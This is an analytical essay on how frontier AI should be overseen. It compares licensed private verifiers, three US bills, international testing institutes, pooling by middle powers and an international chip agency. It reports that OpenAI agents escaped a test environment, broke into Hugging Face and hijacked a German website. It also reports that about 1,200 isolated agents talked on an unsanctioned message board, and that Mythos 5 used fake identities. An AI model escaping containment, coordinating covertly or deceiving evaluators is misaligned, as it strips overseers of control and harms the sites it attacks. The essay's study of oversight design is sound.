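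By the end of summer 2026, the US government had moved some way in this direction. It had helped decide who could use Mythos 5, persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch and obtained a promise of computing power from Anthropic, all without owning either company. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) write that advanced AI has gone from commercial software to something governments view as a strategic national asset.

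Soft control avoids the enormous cost of buying the leading companies and the risk that their engineers would leave after a purchase. The government can concentrate on hacking and weapons while the companies run their ordinary business, and several teams continue to compete.

But informal control is also easier to impose without public consent. A president who wanted to buy the companies would need money from Congress and would have to defend the plan in hearings, while officials can get much of the same control through private letters and an unpublished framework. Competition between companies is also a weaker safeguard if they all depend on the goodwill of the same few officials. Having five companies protects the public from abuse only if at least one of them can refuse the government and survive the consequences. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon, but it estimated that the resulting penalties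 could cost it several billion dollars, and a smaller company might not have survived them.

### Why companies cannot oversee themselves

Developers know their models best and usually see problems first, so oversight proposals rely on them for the first round of checks. But developers have a conflict of interest when those checks find a dangerous flaw. Disclosing it can delay a launch, lead to lawsuits and help competitors, and the employees who find it work for the people who would lose money.

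In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without telling the public, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

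A company may reasonably take some time to investigate an incident before announcing it. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the evening before the Reuters report came out, so the model's first customers had to judge the company's control over its agents without knowing about the May incident. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would stop the company from deciding for itself how long to wait.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before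 safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company needs some rules on confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, in a case that involved contact with an outside evaluator of its models. Even if it acted fairly, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. The law could protect them by guaranteeing a confidential channel to approved testers and barring employers from punishing them for using it.

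Developers also have an interest in weak laws. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among legislators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. In June, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have the power to stop such releases.

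A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked the Senate in September to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also called for mandatory independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also accepts that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but would leave the final decision on each release to the developer.

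### How much extra reviewers help

Several reviewers are more likely than one to find a dangerous flaw in a model if they work independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding the flaw. A single reviewer would miss it 30% of the time, while three independent reviewers would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that in half of cases the three reviewers have the same weaknesses, perhaps because they use the same test questions, so they either all find the flaw or all miss it. They all miss it in 30% of those cases. In the other half they are independent, and all miss it 2.7% of the time. On average, they all miss it about 16% of the time, about six times as often as three fully independent reviewers.

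| Reviewers | How often they share a blind spot | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not apply | 30% |
| 2 | Never | 9% |
| 3 | Never | 2.7% |
| 3 | Half the time | 16% |
| 10 | Half the time | 15% |

Going from three reviewers to ten barely helps if they all share the same blind spot, and two independent reviewers do better than all ten. Finding a second reviewer with different methods, funding and access therefore helps more than hiring several more of the same kind. Seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, AISI discovered the model's fake identities in an exercise that Anthropic had not designed.

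Adding reviewers can also do harm if each has a veto. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly objects to a safe model 10% of the time. If any of them can block a release, they will block a safe model about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), again assuming that they judge independently. That would do serious harm to hospitals waiting for a better security tool. Each reviewer could also sell their decision or be pressured over it.

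A better arrangement is for many bodies to test a model and for one to check their findings and decide. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous models and raises false alarms about 10% of safe ones, while the deciding body confirms 90% of the real flaws reported to it and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. With three independent reviewers, the deciding body would then let through about 12% of dangerous models and block about 5% of safe ones. A single reviewer with a veto would do worse, letting through 30% and blocking 10%. Giving all three reviewers a veto would let through only 2.7% of dangerous models, but would block five times as many safe ones as the deciding body would. If the deciding body confirmed 99% of real flaws, it would let through fewer than 4% of dangerous models.

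These numbers are invented, but a deciding body could plausibly come close to the higher figure, because repeating a test that someone has described is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The weakness is that the deciding body might ignore every warning or use its power against a company it dislikes. It should therefore have to give reasons for its decisions, testers should be free to publish what they can safely disclose, and companies should be able to appeal to a court.

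### Who would hold the five powers

The main proposals divide the powers of oversight in different ways.

| Design | Gets information | Tests | Publishes findings | Decides who may use the model | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers, as in OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI and the verifiers | CAISI before release; verifiers periodically | The developer, along with its response | The developer | The developer |
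| A US regulator, as in three bills before Congress | The Commerce Department | Private verifiers or government evaluators | Mainly the developer, in required reports | The developer, once it may release the model | The federal government |
| A network of testing institutes | Each institute, if the developer agrees | The institutes, sometimes together | The institutes | The developer | The developer and its own government |
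| A pool of middle powers | A joint laboratory, by contract or law | The joint laboratory | The joint laboratory | The developer, except for models the pool runs itself | Each member, in its own market |
| An international agency | The agency, from national regulators and data centres | National institutes | The agency, when it certifies a country's rules | Developers, under national law | National regulators |

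Under all of these designs, AI companies would keep most of their power to decide who may use their models. A German bank that wanted Mythos in April would still have had to persuade Anthropic to give it access. The EU's planned blueprint for structured access addresses this problem more directly, but companies can ignore it.

### Private verifiers under a public licence

Under this design, a public body sets standards and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. OpenAI's blueprint, dated the same day as President Trump's order of 2 June, assigns the licensing to CAISI. Developers above a certain capability level would need regular assessments by certified organisations of the security of their model weights, models used internally, and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI would also test the most capable models itself before release.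 It could recommend changes but not block a launch, and if it missed its legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

Supporters think private verifiers can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, argues that fixed rules will not work for technology that changes so quickly. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for what happens in the real world.

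The main objection is that developers may capture their verifiers. If a developer chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the contract. Competition among verifiers can make this worse, since developers can look for a more lenient one. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

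The licensing body could remove much of the conflict by assigning verifiers to developers, rotating them and paying them from a levy on the industry. It could also withdraw the licence of a verifier that repeatedly missed flaws others found. These rules would make the market less free, but the conflict arises because developers choose their own verifiers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private verifiers are worth creating. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also notes that CAISI's pre-release test would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The deadline protects companies from an open-ended wait like OpenAI's in June, but a government that wanted quick launches could leave CAISI short of staff. A fairer rule would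 let CAISI extend the deadline once if it published its reasons.

Verifiers may also all miss the same problems if they use the same method and the same AI model to apply it. OpenAI wants them to use methods developed by CAISI when they measure progress towards self-improving AI, and to use AI in their assessments. Each licence could require a common set of tests, to make results comparable, plus some that the verifier designs itself, to find problems the common tests miss.

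### An American regulator

By December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July with four other members from both parties. It came out of a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that larger developers would have heavier duties, including independent audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined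 the new version. It sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time.

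The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

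The three current bills also differ from earlier proposals in that none of them overrides stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, and OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

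State laws can be a useful backstop when the federal regulator is understaffed or too close to the industry, but companies can fairly complain that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow and may conflict. Congress could keep the backstop and reduce the conflicts by letting states require information and audits while giving only one federal body the power to stop a model's release.

The main objection to a new regulator is that it would be slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about fourteenfold by the time the rules applied.

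The sponsors' answer is an emergency power to halt dangerous models, which the Commerce Secretary would get almost immediately. But for more than a year, the Secretary would be able to stop a model before the standards for judging it existed. The Commerce Department had much the same problem in June, when it shut down Fable 5 and struggled to explain why. Some legislators wanted such a power even sooner. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill in July, after the Hugging Face attack, that would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

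Congress could avoid repeating this by attaching conditions to the emergency power from the start. An order might lapse after two weeks unless the Secretary gave a court the evidence, in secret if necessary, and named the repair or test result that would end the order. These conditions would specify some of the due process that the Jacobs announcement promises.

The SAFE AI Act would also put standards, tests and the power to block in the same department. Government evaluators with deep access may well find more than a private verifier would, but if they all work for the Secretary, they may share the Secretary's reasons to overlook problems. Adding the independent verifiers from FRONTIER and MONITOR would give companies and the public a second set of results to compare with the government's.

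### Joint tests by several countries

Governments already have a network of AI testing institutes. Belfield lists members in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia. In 2024, the institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the network's first joint exercise, testing Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, for academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to make things up. NIST reported that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments that disagree about whether a model is dangerous may simply have tested it differently.

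An international network is more independent than three offices in one capital. A tester in Singapore may try languages that an American tester would overlook, and neither government can order the other to suppress a result. The first exercise used a model that anyone could download, but testing closed models requires the developers' consent. In September 2026, the US government also showed that it could interrupt even Britain's access.

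Each additional institute also raises the risk of a leak. The institutes can reduce this risk by sharing tests instead of models. The developer's home country could keep the model on a secure machine, run the tests that other institutes send and return the results. The other institutes would need to confirm that the machine was running the right model, perhaps by sending an inspector or comparing its answers with the released version's. They would also learn less than from weeks of free experimentation. This is probably an acceptable compromise for the most dangerous hacking models.

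An agreement on timing would also help. If the host government wants to secure its own systems first, it could have a fixed number of days before the other institutes begin. That would allow for the reason American officials gave in September without letting them extend the delay indefinitely.

### Pooling by middle powers

Countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, perhaps with the EU, could run a joint laboratory. Each country has some experts, but it competes with AI companies for staff and builds many of the same tests as the others. A shared laboratory could offer better careers, buy more computing power and keep a few strong open models running for hospitals and utilities to use if an American supplier cut them off.

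These countries would still have no control over a model that an American company kept in the United States. A British law cannot compel access to such a model, and passing similar laws in five countries would not change that. The US government could also press the members one at a time, offering early access to whichever left the group first.

The middle powers would have more influence as customers. OpenAI recommends that American federal agencies use frontier systems only if they have passed a recognised safety evaluation. The middle powers could adopt the same rule for their own ministries, health services and armed forces, and recognise only evaluations in which their joint laboratory had taken part. A developer that refused such an evaluation would lose several governments' business at once. The rule would need no new international body, and each country could still stop sales in its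 own market if it passed the kind of law the British Commons committee wants.

Such a rule would not cover restricted models that nobody abroad can buy. For those, the middle powers would need to offer the United States something it wants, such as help with securing shared infrastructure or continued supplies of chipmaking equipment. Threatening to withhold the equipment would be risky, because the United States could retaliate by withholding chips.

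### An international agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The AI agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safety rules. Countries would regulate their own developers, and the agency would check whether they did so properly. Unlike the authority in the Baruch Plan, it would not own the dangerous facilities.

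A separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the system. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make what frontier AI needs. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

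Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. One proposal is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with a secret training run cannot solve its puzzle in time. The inspector learns whether the chip was occupied but nothing about the model or the data, so a country could accept such checks without handing over its companies' secrets.

The main objection is that a government could cheat by training a model on chips that the agency did not know about, which puzzles sent to registered chips would not detect. The trade figures suggest that about 220,000 smuggled chips may have reached China in 2026 alone, which would be enough for several frontier training runs.

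Large secret sites would be hard to hide completely. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips would draw 75 to 100 megawatts, which would show up in power supplies and perhaps in satellite images of cooling equipment. Inspectors could then ask to visit. They would need to find only concentrations of chips large enough to train a frontier model, not every smuggled chip. Inspections would work less well if developers learned to train such models with far fewer chips or to spread the work over many small sites. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing power.

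The agency would also take years to build, perhaps decades, so Belfield proposes starting with joint tests by the existing institutes, then agreeing on common safeguards and trying out inspections at a few data centres. Each step would be useful even if the next one failed. For example, if the United States and China each let the other inspect one commercial data centre, they would learn whether the puzzles worked before either had to rely on them.

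China might see the chip agreement as the current American controls under a new name. The agreement would let a country earn access to chips by meeting published safety rules, whereas the current controls keep China's computing power below America's whatever China does. To make the offer credible, Washington would have to promise that China could buy the best chips once certified, even if that let it catch up. Few American politicians are likely to support such a promise now.
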